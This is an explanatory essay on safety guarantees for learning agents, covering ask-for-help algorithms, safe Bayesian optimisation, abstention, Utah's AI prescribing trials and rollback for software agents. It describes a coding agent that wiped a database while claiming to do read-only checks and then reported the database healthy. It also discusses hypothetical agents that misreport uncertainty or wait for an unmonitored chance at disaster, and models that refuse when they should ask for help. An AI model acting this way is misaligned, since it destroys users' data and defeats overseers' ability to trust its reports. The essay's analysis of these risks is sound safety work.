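The measured error rates show how far a good detector is from the one in the proof. To catch 95% of the steps after a fault, the new alarm also went off on 12.8% of comparable fault-free steps, compared with 22.0% for the best earlier detector. If the delivery robot's familiarity test had the new alarm's rates, then over a million steps the limit on added risk would be 0.6, and the robot would ask roughly 128,000 unnecessary questions. A real fault usually lasts many steps, so an alarm that misses one step may catch the next, but the proof counts the harm that each step could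 do.

The new alarm's timing is also a problem. It took an average of 11 steps to detect a fault when its threshold was set to give false alarms on about 5% of fault-free steps. At ten decisions a second, a car travelling at 30 miles an hour would cover about 15 metres in those 11 steps. The alarm also checks each movement after it has happened, whereas the ask-for-help agent has to decide whether to ask for help before it acts.

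Some faults remained hard to detect. In two of the tasks, the researchers simulated delayed sensor data by taking recordings of fault-free runs and replacing the later observations with ones from up to ten steps earlier. The alarm's AUROC on these recordings was only about 0.68, because an old observation looks normal.

The study also casts doubt on some earlier results. Researchers often compare a detector's scores after a fault with its scores earlier in the same run, but those scores tend to drift even when nothing is wrong. Under this method, 8 of the 15 detectors appeared to find faults in runs that had none. In previous work by the same group, one detector scored 0.90 when judged this way but 0.54, little better than chance, when compared with a fault-free run at the same moment.

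### Roads and hospitals

Safety engineers begin by writing down the conditions in which a system is supposed to work, called its operational design domain. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) uses traffic signs to show how a system can fail inside that domain as well as outside it.

A Chinese sign is outside the domain of a car built for Europe. A rare European sign is inside it, but the training images may include too few examples for the car to learn it. The network may also fail to learn a third sign that appears often enough in training, because of how its developers trained it. The familiarity test has a reasonable chance of flagging the first two signs. The third looks familiar, so a test based on distance won't flag it. In the ask-for-help algorithm, only the random lessons would reveal that the learner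 keeps getting the third sign wrong.

Unfamiliar inputs can also have ordinary causes. Hodge and colleagues mention worn camera mountings, heavier fog than the designers expected, and a program that reads a Fahrenheit temperature as Celsius. In the last case the environment hasn't changed, so a mentor who can see that the day is mild would wonder why the system was asking for help.

Real cars have flagged some unfamiliar situations and missed others. The Waymo car that stopped for the school bus in Austin sent an appropriate query but received a wrong answer. In the fatal Uber crash of 2018, the failure came earlier. As Plaut notes, the NTSB found that the car's inability to identify a pedestrian crossing away from a normal crosswalk contributed to the crash. Single incidents like these don't give a miss rate. To estimate one, investigators would need to know how often a fleet meets unfamiliar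 situations and how often it requests help with them.

In medicine, a situation may be unfamiliar to an agent because the data come from a different hospital. Plaut cites a 2018 study by Zech and colleagues, who trained networks to detect pneumonia on X-rays from one hospital. The networks did worse on X-rays from other hospitals than on new ones from the original hospital. The disease was the same, so a doctor looking at the images might see no reason to flag them as unfamiliar.

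When unfamiliar cases are rare, even an accurate detector raises many false alarms for each one it finds. Suppose 10 scans in every 10,000 are unfamiliar. A detector that catches 95% of unfamiliar scans and raises a false alarm on 5% of ordinary ones would flag about 510 scans, of which 9 or 10 would be unfamiliar. Whether that is acceptable depends on what happens to the flagged scans. In the Swedish mammography trial, at least one radiologist read every scan anyway, so 500 false alarms would have meant 500 second readings. In a clinic where the system normally acted alone, they would mean 500 extra appointments with a doctor. Raising the detector's threshold would reduce that number, but more unfamiliar scans would then go through without anyone looking at them.

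### Whether language models admit ignorance

A software agent built on a language model has no short list of recorded states to compare with its current one. Developers train the model on an enormous amount of text, which they seldom publish, so outsiders can't say exactly what is unfamiliar to it. Researchers therefore usually test a related ability, whether the model can tell when it doesn't know something.

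An agent seems to have the information it needs to recognize an unfamiliar situation. Plaut and two colleagues gave multiple-choice questions from five data sets to 15 language models and recorded the probability that each model assigned to its chosen answer. In models fine-tuned for chat, this probability was a poor guide to how often the model was right, so a probability of 90% did not mean that nine in ten answers were correct. But answers with higher probabilities were still more likely to be correct, and this relationship was stronger in more capable models. An alarm needs only this ranking, since a designer can choose the threshold by experiment. However, multiple-choice questions are much simpler than a long task with tools.

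A model may recognize that it doesn't know something and still not ask for help. The Decoder, a technology news site, describes a test called ProactiveBench, which gives models that handle images and text 18,000 problems they can't solve without human input. If some blocks hide an object, for example, the model should ask someone to move them. The Decoder reports that models tend to either invent an answer or refuse. Refusing is often safe, but it doesn't get the agent the information it needs to continue.

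Refusing can be useful when an agent has tools that could do damage. Bonagiri and colleagues (2025), whose results Plaut summarises, used the ToolEmu tasks to test whether agents would stop when a job looked risky. They added one of two instructions to the usual prompt. In the short one, they told the agent only that it could quit at any time. In the longer one, they told it to quit if, for instance, it could not rule out negative consequences or needed more information to act safely. A language model then rated each run from 0 to 3 for safety and for helpfulness.

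| Instruction | Average change in safety | Average change in helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Agent may quit | +0.17 | −0.01 |
| Agent must quit in listed situations | +0.40 | −0.03 |

These are averages over 12 models and 144 tasks. The longer instruction, a single paragraph that anyone can add to a prompt, helped commercial models such as Claude, Gemini and GPT most, raising their safety scores by 0.64 on average.

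It is less clear that quitting caused the improvement. Plaut points out that any reminder to be careful might have had a similar effect, and he and his colleagues plan to test a prompt that mentions safety but not quitting. The scores also don't measure how often an agent continued when it should have quit, which the guarantee depends on.

### Agents that would avoid asking

Plaut also considers the objection that a misaligned agent, one whose aims conflict with its designers', would deliberately misreport its uncertainty to avoid asking for help. He agrees that this is probably true, but he intends the method for the training that is supposed to produce an aligned agent, which may continue after deployment, rather than as a monitor for bad behaviour in deployed systems. The designers would make the agent uncertain about its true objective, so it would have its own reason to ask for help: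 it could learn more about that objective from the answers.

This is a fair limit on the claims made for the method, but designers still have to find out whether the training worked. They can't tell from the number of queries. In the theorem of Plaut and colleagues, a falling share of queries is a sign of success, but the share would also fall if an agent had simply stopped reporting its doubts.

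The objection has less force against the algorithm in the theorem, because a fixed rule determines when the learner asks for help. The rule looks for a nearby recorded state in which the mentor chose the action the learner now proposes, and it sends a query if there is none. The learner can influence the result only through its choice of action. When a language model is told to quit if a task looks risky, the same network does the task and decides whether to stop. A designer could separate these two functions by running the familiarity test in another program.

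That program would be harder to fool if it examined the agent's command and the address the command was about to reach, rather than the agent's own description of what it was doing. Just before the coding agent wiped Wisp's database, it wrote that it was doing read-only checks, so a test based on that description would have found nothing unusual. That agent was mistaken, but a hostile one could write the same sentence on purpose.

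The random lessons also let designers estimate how often the learner is wrong when it doesn't ask, by comparing its proposals with the mentor's answers. The learner can't behave better only during lessons, because it makes each proposal before the algorithm decides whether the step will be a lesson. With 100,000 lessons in a million steps, an error that occurs once in every 1,000 steps would turn up in about 100 lessons. A learner that waited for a single opportunity to do something disastrous would be much harder to catch, since there is a 90% chance that step would not be a lesson.

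## Guarantees that use prior knowledge instead of a mentor

If nobody is available to answer an agent's questions, the designer can supply the missing knowledge before the run starts. The simplest way is to tell the agent exactly which actions cause harm, but this requires the designer to know every danger and leaves the agent nothing to learn about safety. Other methods need less knowledge because they start from one way of acting that the designer knows to be safe, assume a limit on how quickly danger can appear, and let the agent explore from there.

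### Widening a safe set step by step

Bayesian optimisation finds good settings for a machine in few tests. After each test, a program updates a statistical model of how the settings affect the result and uses the model to choose the next test. SafeOpt, a version from 2015, also requires every test to be safe.

Suppose an engineer uses SafeOpt to tune a drone's gain, a number between 0 and 1 that determines how hard the motors correct an error. On each test flight, the engineer measures how close the drone came to a wall. This distance must never fall below 0.5 metres.

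1. The engineer supplies a gain that is known to be safe, say 0.2, and the drone flies with it.
2. The program fits a Gaussian process to the measurements. This model gives a best estimate μ and a standard deviation σ for every gain, including those the drone hasn't tried. The error bars run from μ − βσ to μ + βσ, where the number β sets their width.
3. The program works out which gains are safe. Suppose the lower end of the error bar at 0.2 is 1.2 metres, and the engineer knows that the distance changes by at most 5 metres per unit of gain. Moving from 0.2 to 0.34 can then reduce the distance by at most 0.14 × 5 = 0.7 metres, to 0.5. Every gain between 0.06 and 0.34 is therefore safe.
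4. Within this safe set, the program picks out gains that might turn out to be the best and gains whose results might prove further gains safe. It tests whichever of these has the widest error bars and returns to step 2.

The engineer chooses a confidence level, such as 99%. With at least that probability, the drone never makes an unsafe flight, and the program eventually gets close to the best gain it can reach safely. However, the program can't cross a range of unsafe gains, so if gains from 0.5 to 0.6 are unsafe and the best gain is 0.8, it never reaches 0.8.

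SafeOpt has a narrower task than the ask-for-help agent because it looks for one good setting, while the agent needs an action for every state. SafeOpt also assumes that one test doesn't affect the next, so somebody has to return the drone to its starting point between tests. The method suits machines whose settings can be adjusted in small steps. A software agent choosing between listing files and deleting them has no series of small, safe steps that leads from one to the other.

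Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig (2016), in *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints*, extended SafeOpt to handle several safety limits separate from performance, since a drone can follow its path closely on average and still overshoot dangerously. They tuned linear and nonlinear control laws on a real four-rotor drone, and used what the program had learned at one flying speed to tune the controller for others. They reported that the method was fast, automatic and safe. They argued that robotics engineers can often get a safe but mediocre starting point from a simulator or from experience.

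### A limit that engineers cannot calculate

The quadrotor flights are evidence that the method can work on a real robot, but the proof applies only if the error bars are wide enough. The distance to the wall could drop sharply at some gain between those the drone has tried, no matter how many it has tried. To rule this out, the proof needs a limit on how complicated the unknown function can be.

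The limit applies to a function's norm in a reproducing kernel Hilbert space. The engineer chooses the kernel, a formula for how closely the results at two settings should resemble each other. The space contains functions built by adding weighted copies of the kernel, each centred on a different setting. The norm measures how much weight the copies carry, accounting for overlaps between them. If the kernel gives two neighbouring settings a correlation of 0.9, a function with the value 2 at both has a norm of at least about 2.1. A function that falls from 2 to −2 between them has a norm of at least about 8.9, so a limit of 5 would rule out the sudden fall.

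If B is the limit on the norm, the width of the error bars is set by

β = B + an allowance for measurement noise

The allowance grows with the confidence the engineer demands, and calculating it requires a known limit on the size of the noise.

In *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) reported that, as far as they knew, every existing implementation had replaced the formula for β with a shortcut, usually a fixed number. An early quadrotor study by Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause used 2, and other researchers used 3 or 4. If the true norm is 10, the formula requires error bars at least five times as wide as those from a β of 2. The shortcut lets the program explore much faster, but the safety guarantee no longer holds.

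To see whether this matters, Fiedler and colleagues generated an artificial function and ran SafeOpt on it 10,000 times from random safe starting points. They set the confidence level for the proven formula at 99%.

| How the program set its error bars | Runs with at least one unsafe test |
|---|---|
| β fixed at 2 | 2,862 |
| Proven formula, with the norm set too low, at 2.5 | 1,338 |
| Proven formula, with the true norm | 0 |

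These figures come from a single function. The safety threshold was only slightly below the function's average value, so a large share of the settings were unsafe. A machine with more room for error would probably have fewer violations. In a broader check with 100 random functions, error bars with a β of 2 failed to contain the true function in 27% of data sets on average. The rate varied enormously between functions, and an engineer can't know whether a new machine's function has a high or low rate.

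Tuning β by trial and error doesn't solve the problem, because the errors would be the accidents SafeOpt is supposed to prevent. The zero in the last row was possible only because the researchers had built the function and knew its norm. Mathematicians can express the norm in many ways, but Fiedler and colleagues found none that turns ordinary engineering knowledge into a number. Guessing high is safe but can leave the program stuck at its starting point, because the error bars are too wide to prove any other setting safe.

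### Relying on a slope and a noise limit

Fiedler and colleagues' alternative, LoSBO, ignores the error bars when it decides what is safe. It uses only two numbers: a Lipschitz constant L, which is the fastest that safety can change with the setting, and a limit E on the measurement error. If the program measures a value y at one setting, then at another setting a distance d away,

true value ≥ y − E − Ld

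The measurement can be too high by at most E, and the true value can fall by at most L times the distance. If the drone measures 1.5 metres at a gain of 0.2, with an E of 0.2 metres and an L of 5, every gain within 0.16 of that one is safe. The guarantee holds with certainty, and the engineer can adjust β freely because it now affects only how efficiently the program searches. But LoSBO loses the proof that the search will succeed. Fiedler and colleagues suspect that it could fail to explore in some unusual cases, though they saw no such failure in their experiments.

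An engineer can at least reason about L. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe, 2025) suggests deriving it from physical knowledge or a detailed simulation, and says practitioners must judge case by case whether it is reliable. Estimating L from tests on the machine would be circular, because those tests would already have to be safe.

The noise limit can also fail, because no finite E covers every error if errors follow a normal distribution. If E is three standard deviations, the chance that at least one of 100 measurements is too high by more than E is about 13%. If E is five standard deviations, the chance falls to about 0.003%, but each measurement proves fewer new settings safe. One bad measurement doesn't necessarily lead to an unsafe test, since the true slope is usually gentler than L.

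### Estimating the norm from data

Other researchers have tried to fix the original approach by estimating the norm during the run. In *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025), they object that a Lipschitz constant is also unknown in practice and about as hard to estimate. In their example, a tiny change in a setting has a huge effect. A controller that multiplies a drone's drift by 0.9999 on every step is stable and almost eliminates the drift after 100,000 steps, but one that multiplies it by 1.0001 is unstable and makes the drift 22,000 times as large. A Lipschitz constant that covers this jump would be enormous, and so would the norm.

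The first version of their method appeared in *PACSBO* (Tokmak, Schön and Baumann, 2024). The program generates many random functions that fit the measurements so far and calculates the norm of each. It then assumes that the average of these norms is at least as large as the real function's norm. With more measurements, the random functions can differ less from the real one, so the estimate becomes tighter.

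The 2025 version instead assumes that the real function's norm and the random functions' norms are independent draws from the same distribution. The real norm is then unlikely to exceed nearly all of 1,000 random ones, so the program can use one of the largest as its limit. Both versions also calculate separate norms for small regions around the tested settings, because the sharpest changes probably lie in unsafe regions that the program never enters.

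In a test with 200 artificial functions, the norm estimate was too low for only two. The program also tuned two settings of a controller that keeps a real pendulum balanced upright with a motor, and it ran no unsafe test in 30 rounds. But the guarantee behind these experiments was fairly weak. With the published settings, the theorem gives 99% confidence that a run has at least a 0.9 × 0.99, or about 89%, chance of being safe. The 0.9 allows for a 10% chance that the norm estimate is too low. Reducing that chance to 0.01% would take at least 66,000 random functions per estimate, which a computer could probably manage.

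The assumption that the real function comes from the program's random generator is a bigger problem than the percentages. A real machine has one fixed function, which nobody drew from that generator. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that their method in effect imposes a prior belief about what real functions look like. If a motor overheats suddenly just beyond the settings tested so far, and the generator rarely produces functions with such a jump, the estimate may be too low. The proof depends on the designer having allowed for the real function in advance, just as the ask-for-help agent's proof depends on realizability.

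### Tuning a brain stimulator

Deep brain stimulation uses an implanted electrode to suppress tremor in people with Parkinson's disease or essential tremor. A clinician normally finds the right contact and voltage by trial and error, which can take several visits. Sarikhani, Ferleger and colleagues automated this search in *Automated deep brain stimulation programming with safety constraints for tremor suppression* (2022). A smartwatch measured the tremor, and patients rated any side effects from 0 (none) to 3 (severe).

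In the first phase, a clinician set the highest voltage the program could use for each of ten patients. In the second, with seven patients, safe Bayesian optimisation found the limits itself, starting at 1 volt on each contact and going no higher than 5. It needed to try about 18 settings per patient, compared with 25 for a systematic search that the group had tested on other patients. The chosen settings reduced tremor about as much as the clinicians' settings. Three of the seven patients preferred the program's setting, one preferred the clinician's and three had no preference.

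The safe starting point is credible because one volt is low for these devices, all the patients had received their implants at least six months earlier, and the staff could switch the stimulation off quickly. The starting point would be less certain to be safe for a patient whose implant had never been switched on.

The case for a smooth response is weaker. Side effects such as tingling generally get worse as the voltage rises, and the researchers built this into their model. But they left out the Lipschitz constant, a common shortcut that makes the safe set grow more aggressively. To compensate, they capped each increase by hand. In the basic mode, the limit could rise by at most 1 volt if the patient had felt nothing and half a volt after a mild side effect. It stopped rising after a moderate or severe one. Much of the protection therefore came from the caps and the off switch, as it would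 with a careful clinician.

The study also defined the outcome to avoid as a severe side effect, and most of the side effects it looked for disappear when the current stops. A seizure is more serious, and *Failure modes and mitigations for Bayesian optimization of neuromodulation parameters* (Dastin-van Rijn and Widge, 2025) warns that slightly too much current in the wrong place can start one, and that safe limits differ between patients. Raising the voltage slowly helps only if milder symptoms appear first. Seven patients are also too few to establish a low risk. Even if none of them had a severe reaction, the true rate could be as high as 35% per patient, at 95% confidence.

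Noise makes the approach harder still in psychiatry, where effects are often small. In one brain stimulation study that Dastin-van Rijn and Widge discuss, the treatment changed reaction times by only 0.185 standard deviations. Shrinking an ordinary 95% error bar to the size of that effect would take about 117 measurements at a single setting.

In a second example, *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, Sui, Zhuang and colleagues (2018) used a program to choose spinal stimulation for patients with spinal cord injuries. The program first widened the safe set, then searched within it for the best treatment. They report that it explored a larger safe region than expert physicians did and found better stimulation. Their proof still requires limits on both the norm and the slope, so Fiedler and colleagues' objection applies too.

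### Constrained decision processes

In SafeOpt, one test doesn't change the conditions of the next, but a robot's actions affect what happens later. A constrained Markov decision process models these effects as an ordinary Markov decision process does, but it includes costs as well as rewards. In the standard version, the agent must earn as much reward as it can while keeping its expected cost below a limit, such as 0.05 collisions per delivery.

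According to Liaw and Plaut, methods that learn without ever breaking the limit generally start from a safe policy and assume that the cost of any one step has a maximum and that the safe policy stays below the limit by a known margin. The agent can use that margin to explore. For example, suppose the limit is 0.05 collisions per delivery, the safe policy causes 0.01, and an untested policy causes at most 1. The agent can use the untested policy on 4% of deliveries, because the expected cost is then at most 0.96 × 0.01 + 0.04 × 1, or 0.0496.

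This is reasonable if a collision means a dented parcel. If it means a death, the agent could kill someone on every delivery it uses for exploration and still satisfy the constraint. A stricter limit prevents this but leaves almost no room to explore. With a limit of one death in a million deliveries, the margin can't exceed one in a million, so the agent can try a possibly fatal policy on at most about one delivery in a million.

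The standard theorems also assume that the environment resets after every episode or that the agent can find a way back from every state. The agent must observe its costs to learn from them. The table compares these requirements with the three settings.

| Requirement | Cars and robots | Clinical AI | Software agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| A safe policy with a known margin | Plausible for a slow robot, very hard to measure for a car | Standard care, where its complication rates are known | Reading without writing, if the permissions enforce it |
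| Resets | Possible on a test track | A new patient arrives, but the last one stays harmed | Possible for files with a backup, but not for leaked secrets |
| Observed costs | Crashes are visible but rare | Some harm appears only years later | Deletions and leaks can go unnoticed |

For a car, the margin is the hardest part to establish. To be 95% confident that a driving policy causes less than one death per 100 million miles, a company would need to drive about 300 million miles without a death, and any change to the policy would weaken that evidence.

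Costs are often harder to observe for the other two. A doctor may never learn that a patient she sent home had cancer, in which case the system would record a success. The coding agent that wiped Wisp's database reported afterwards that the database was healthy. An agent that learned its costs from such reports would conclude that the command was safe.

### An agent that may decline to act

Liaw and Plaut study an agent that has neither a mentor nor a known margin, but can always decline to act. The agent already has a policy that works well in familiar situations, and for each input it either commits to that policy or abstains. Abstaining always earns 0, while committing earns at most 1 but can lose any amount.

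In the model, unfamiliarity is the distance from a central point where the policy is known to earn a positive reward. The reward for committing changes by at most L per unit of distance, an assumption similar to local generalization. The agent sees a reward only when it commits, so it learns nothing from abstaining and has to learn from its own mistakes.

The algorithm always abstains outside a ball of radius ln T around the central point, where T is the number of inputs. It divides the ball into small cubes. In each cube, it commits until its average reward there is below zero, even after a generous allowance for error. From then on, it always abstains in that cube.

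Liaw and Plaut also proved two limits of such agents. An agent that always commits on its first input, however strange, can have an infinite expected loss if extreme inputs are common enough. But caution can't help if every input is very far from the central point, because the agent then has no safe way to find out whether committing is worthwhile. In that case, no algorithm can guarantee that its average regret will shrink.

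For inputs drawn independently from one fixed distribution, the regret is at most a constant times

(L + v) × T^((n+1)/(n+2)) × (ln T)^(n+1) + T × (chance that an input lies outside the ball)

where v is the variance of the noise in the rewards and n is the number of dimensions. Average regret therefore shrinks to zero in the long run, but the run has to be extremely long. With two dimensions, a million inputs, and L + v and the constant both equal to 1, the first term is about 83 million. An agent that always abstained would lose at most a million. The ball contains about 600,000 cubes (squares, in two dimensions), so most of them would see only one or two inputs. The first term falls below 0.1 per input only after about 10^25 inputs.

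The second term can also shrink slowly. If the probability that an input lies at distance r or more is 1/r, the agent abstains because of distance on 7% of a million inputs and on nearly 4% of a trillion.

The guarantee allows serious mistakes inside the ball, where the agent is willing to experiment. With a million inputs, the radius is about 14, regardless of L. If L is 1, a single commitment can lose at most about 14 units of reward. If L is 100,000, an accident that loses a million units of reward can lie only 10 units from the central point, which is inside the ball. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that an error in their model is irreparable only for a fixed horizon, because a long enough run can always make up for it. That is a weaker idea of catastrophe than an inescapable trap or a death.

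The assumption about inputs is stronger than smoothness. Like smoothness, it fits a clinic best, because one new patient usually has little to do with the next. It fails on a road, where the scene at one moment largely determines the scene a tenth of a second later. It also fails for a coding agent, because the agent's own commands produce many of its inputs.

The model also assumes that doing nothing is harmless for every input. Like waiting for a mentor, doing nothing is safe for most of a coding agent's commands but not for a car on a motorway. A diagnostic system can decline a case, but the patient is safe only if a doctor takes over, so the hospital still needs someone who acts much like a mentor. Because the model treats inputs as independent, it excludes situations in which an earlier action makes stopping dangerous.

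### Learning when to be careful

A designer may not know which cautious action is right for a new situation. *Learning to Be Cautious* (Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues, 2025) tests whether an agent can work this out for itself. The agent trains a group of neural networks to predict rewards and treats disagreement among their predictions as uncertainty. It then samples several possible reward functions from the group and looks for a policy that does well under the worst of them. If the predictions differ for an unfamiliar action but agree that asking for help or standing still would bring an acceptable reward, this method favors the cautious option.

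The researchers built a series of tasks in which the cautious behaviour became less and less obvious, and the agent behaved cautiously in all of them without task-specific safety information. This removes some of the designer's work, but it relies on the networks disagreeing when their answers are unreliable. In the CoinRun experiments, a detector based on disagreement did no better than handing over control at random. If the networks had all learned to assign value to the right-hand wall instead of the coin, they would agree, and the agent would not act cautiously.

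## Changing the deployment so that the assumptions hold

A designer can also change the deployment instead of the algorithm. A company can keep an agent away from situations it hasn't learned to handle, or have people check its work until it has a track record. Both measures bring the theorem's conditions closer to holding. The company can also arrange for someone to undo the agent's mistakes, which turns some catastrophes into ordinary errors.

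### Keeping the agent in a small domain

A driverless taxi's operational design domain usually limits it to a mapped area, certain types of road and certain kinds of weather. In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles writes these limits into a company's permit. In September 2021, it allowed Cruise to charge for rides in parts of San Francisco, but only between 10 pm and 6 am and at up to 30 miles an hour. Waymo's permit allowed speeds of up to 65 miles an hour and extended into a second county. Both companies could operate in rain and light fog.

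The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) ties each medical device to an intended use. In 2018, it authorised IDx-DR, a program that checks photographs of the retina for damage caused by diabetes. The program is for adults with diabetes who have not been diagnosed with the eye disease. It works with one model of camera and has two possible results: see an eye specialist, or come back in a year.

Utah has gone further by letting some AI systems prescribe. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can relax state rules for a supervised trial. The office's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes one such trial, in which a system from Nolla Health diagnoses mild acne and treats it with approved topical drugs. The system must turn away or refer anyone who is under 18, is pregnant or breastfeeding, or has severe acne.

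Restrictions like these help with learnability, local generalization and the familiarity test. If a designer holds five of a robot's seven variables constant, the number of steps needed to bring the theorem's main factor down to 0.1 falls from 10^16 to 10^6. Keeping cars off icy roads lowers L by removing some of the cases where similar-looking states require very different speeds. It is also much easier to check whether a car has crossed a boundary on a map than to check whether a state is unfamiliar in general.

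But the limits cover only a few variables, and danger can come from others. Waymo's cars, for example, were inside their permitted area when the power failed in San Francisco. A car also can't leave its domain the moment fog thickens, so it needs a safe way to stop. In the acne trial, the system can exclude pregnant patients only if their pregnancies are known.

### Utah's trial of prescription renewals

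Utah's best-known trial reduces supervision in stages. Since January 2026, a system from the company Doctronic has handled requests to renew prescriptions that a doctor or other licensed provider originally wrote. It checks the patient's identity, a photograph of the label and a prescription database, then asks about side effects, allergies, symptoms and other medicines. If the case fits the guidelines, it recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days. Otherwise, it refers the patient to a doctor.

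The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic Final Agreement* (2026) set out three phases:

1. For the first 250 patients, a doctor reviews every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
2. For the next 1,000 patients, the system sends renewals directly, and doctors review all of them afterwards.
3. From then on, doctors review 5–10% of renewals each month.

In the first phase, the patient waits for the doctor, which satisfies the condition that answers arrive in time. The reviews also test whether the system has learned what doctors would do and whether it refers the right cases.

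The state later changed the first threshold. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, each group of medicines now moves to the second phase separately, once the system has filled 250 prescriptions in that group and the office approves. The original rule allowed an average of little more than one patient per medicine across the roughly 190 on the list. A medicine that accounts for one renewal in 1,000 would have had a 78% chance of not appearing among the first 250.

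The new rule still relies on something like local generalization, because it treats medicines within a group as similar. The agreement's drug list puts aspirin in the same class as apixaban, a blood thinner that can cause serious bleeding. If the review groups follow these classes, 250 renewals that were mostly for aspirin would reveal little about how the system handles apixaban.

### What the first results show

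TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports results from the first five months. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, they wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. The system referred the remaining 28% of cases to doctors, who considered 31% of these referrals overcautious.

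If we treat the referral rule as a familiarity test, these figures give rough error rates. In about 6.5% of all requests, the system would have renewed but the first doctor wanted more information, which doesn't mean that the renewal would have hurt anyone. In about 8.7%, the system made a referral that the doctor thought unnecessary. After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents, and Doctronic rated none of the disagreements above "minor-to-moderate risk". Outside testers did find possible vulnerabilities to deliberate misuse.

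Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives a higher agreement figure of 97%, the share of recommendations that at least one of two doctors approved. But the second doctor saw only cases in which the first had asked for more information, so the second opinion could only raise the figure. A fairer test would also have a second doctor check some of the first doctor's approvals. The figure also comes from a small sample reviewed by Doctronic's own doctors, although the state has started an independent evaluation. State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical licensing board, reports that doctors agreed with the system about as often as with each other.

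The reviewers also judged each case from the information the system had gathered. Sildenafil and nitroglycerin, which are dangerous to take together, are both on the drug list. If a man asks for more sildenafil without mentioning his nitroglycerin, and the prescription database doesn't show it, the system and the doctor may both approve the renewal, and the case would count as agreement. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (May 2026) considered whether to make the trial conditional on access to patients' existing health records, which would reduce this risk.

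Members of the medical licensing board asked the state to halt the trial because of side effects and drug interactions. The state replied in *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (Utah Department of Commerce, 2026) that a doctor was approving every renewal before it went out. That answer is reasonable for the first phase but doesn't apply to the later ones. *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) reported in July that the company expected to move to fully automated renewals soon. The published results cover only the first phase, so they don't show how the system performs on its own.

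### A fixed threshold or a gradual decline

If doctors found no dangerous renewals among 250 patients, the true rate could still be as high as 1.2%, at 95% confidence. If they still had found none after 1,250 patients, the upper limit would be 0.24%, which would allow up to 240 dangerous renewals in every 100,000.

A second Utah trial, of Legion Health's system for renewing psychiatric medicines, sets thresholds for agreement with doctors. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, the system must agree with doctors on more than 98% of its first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000. The first threshold allows at most four disagreements, so a system with a true agreement rate of 97% would have about a 13% chance of passing it. Doctronic's 91% would be well below both thresholds, if the state counted agreement in the same way.

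The ask-for-help algorithm has no threshold at which review stops. Its familiarity queries become rarer, but its random lessons continue at the same rate throughout, making up 10% of steps in the delivery robot's million-step run. Utah's third phase looks rather similar, with referrals instead of familiarity queries and a monthly sample of 5–10% instead of lessons.

The continuing sample can make a large difference. In the earlier example, a doctor prescribes a drug above a single cut-off. After 250 reviewed patients, an agent learning that rule is wrong about at most 0.8% of patients on average. The table shows the upper limit on its expected mistakes over the next 100,000 patients.

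| Review after the first 250 patients | Expected mistakes |
|---|---|
| None | 800 |
| A random 10% of patients | 74 |
| Every patient | 12 |

Real prescribing is much more complicated than one cut-off, but the same reasoning applies. If feedback stops when the review ends, the error rate stays at that level and the number of mistakes grows in proportion to the number of patients. Continuing to review a sample keeps the error rate falling.

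This works only if the company uses the reviews to improve the system, but the improved system is no longer the one that the doctors checked in the first phase. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals where it has been overcautious. That would save some patients an unnecessary wait, but it might also approve renewals that a doctor should see. The state has said it isn't in a hurry to reduce overcaution.

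Another weakness of the second phase is that a doctor who reviews a renewal afterwards may be too late to prevent harm. Reviewing afterwards is safest when a phone call can still correct the mistake, such as a repeat prescription for a medicine the patient no longer needs. The acne trial also has a safeguard that the theorem lacks, which is that after a severe adverse event, doctors must go back to reviewing every prescription.

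### Undoing a software agent's mistakes

With software, a company can often make mistakes reversible, so that it doesn't need perfect judgement. A sandbox is an isolated environment where an agent can change or delete things without affecting the live system. A snapshot records a system's state so that someone can restore it later. If a restore always worked, the agent could reach every earlier state again, and the ordinary theorems about learning by trial and error would apply.

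A system can take frequent snapshots with little slowdown. *Planarian* (2026) describes one that takes a snapshot after every command and stores new copies only of data that the agent changes. The researchers recorded an agent's commands on nine system-administration tasks and replayed them with and without snapshots. Planarian's snapshots added 1% to the running time, compared with 20% for full snapshots. The experiment measured speed, so it doesn't show how much damage the system would prevent in real use.

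Restoring a snapshot also removes any good work done since it was taken. *EvoUndo* (2026) tested this on 300 tasks in which an agent made one change to its own supporting software and then another, and the first had to be undone while keeping the second. Restoring a full snapshot failed every time. Restoring a snapshot of only the affected part worked much better, but that requires identifying exactly what the first change affected.

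Another approach is to prepare an undo action for each step, such as cancelling a booking. *POLAR* (2026) describes SagaLLM, a system that prepares these actions and runs them in reverse order if a task fails. Another system, STRATUS, saves a checkpoint for each group of actions and reverses the group if a measure of severity gets worse.

These changes apply only to systems the company controls. *Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes an agent's context, which developers can always roll back, from the outside world, which they can roll back only in part. Outside its own systems, the company may only be able to limit the damage.

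| Mistake | What someone can still do | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting a file | Restore a snapshot | The loss of later work |
| Paying the wrong person | Ask for the money back | A recipient who has spent it |
| Sending a message to the wrong person | Send a correction | A recipient who has read it |
| Leaking a password | Change the password | Data that an intruder has already copied |
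| Leaking medical records | Ask people to delete them | Copies that nobody can trace |

Rolling back an agent can cause a second mistake. If a developer restores an agent to the moment before it made a payment, the payment still stands, but the agent has no record of it and may pay again. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores the agent's context and environment together but keeps a memory of earlier attempts, which could prevent a second payment if that memory includes the first.

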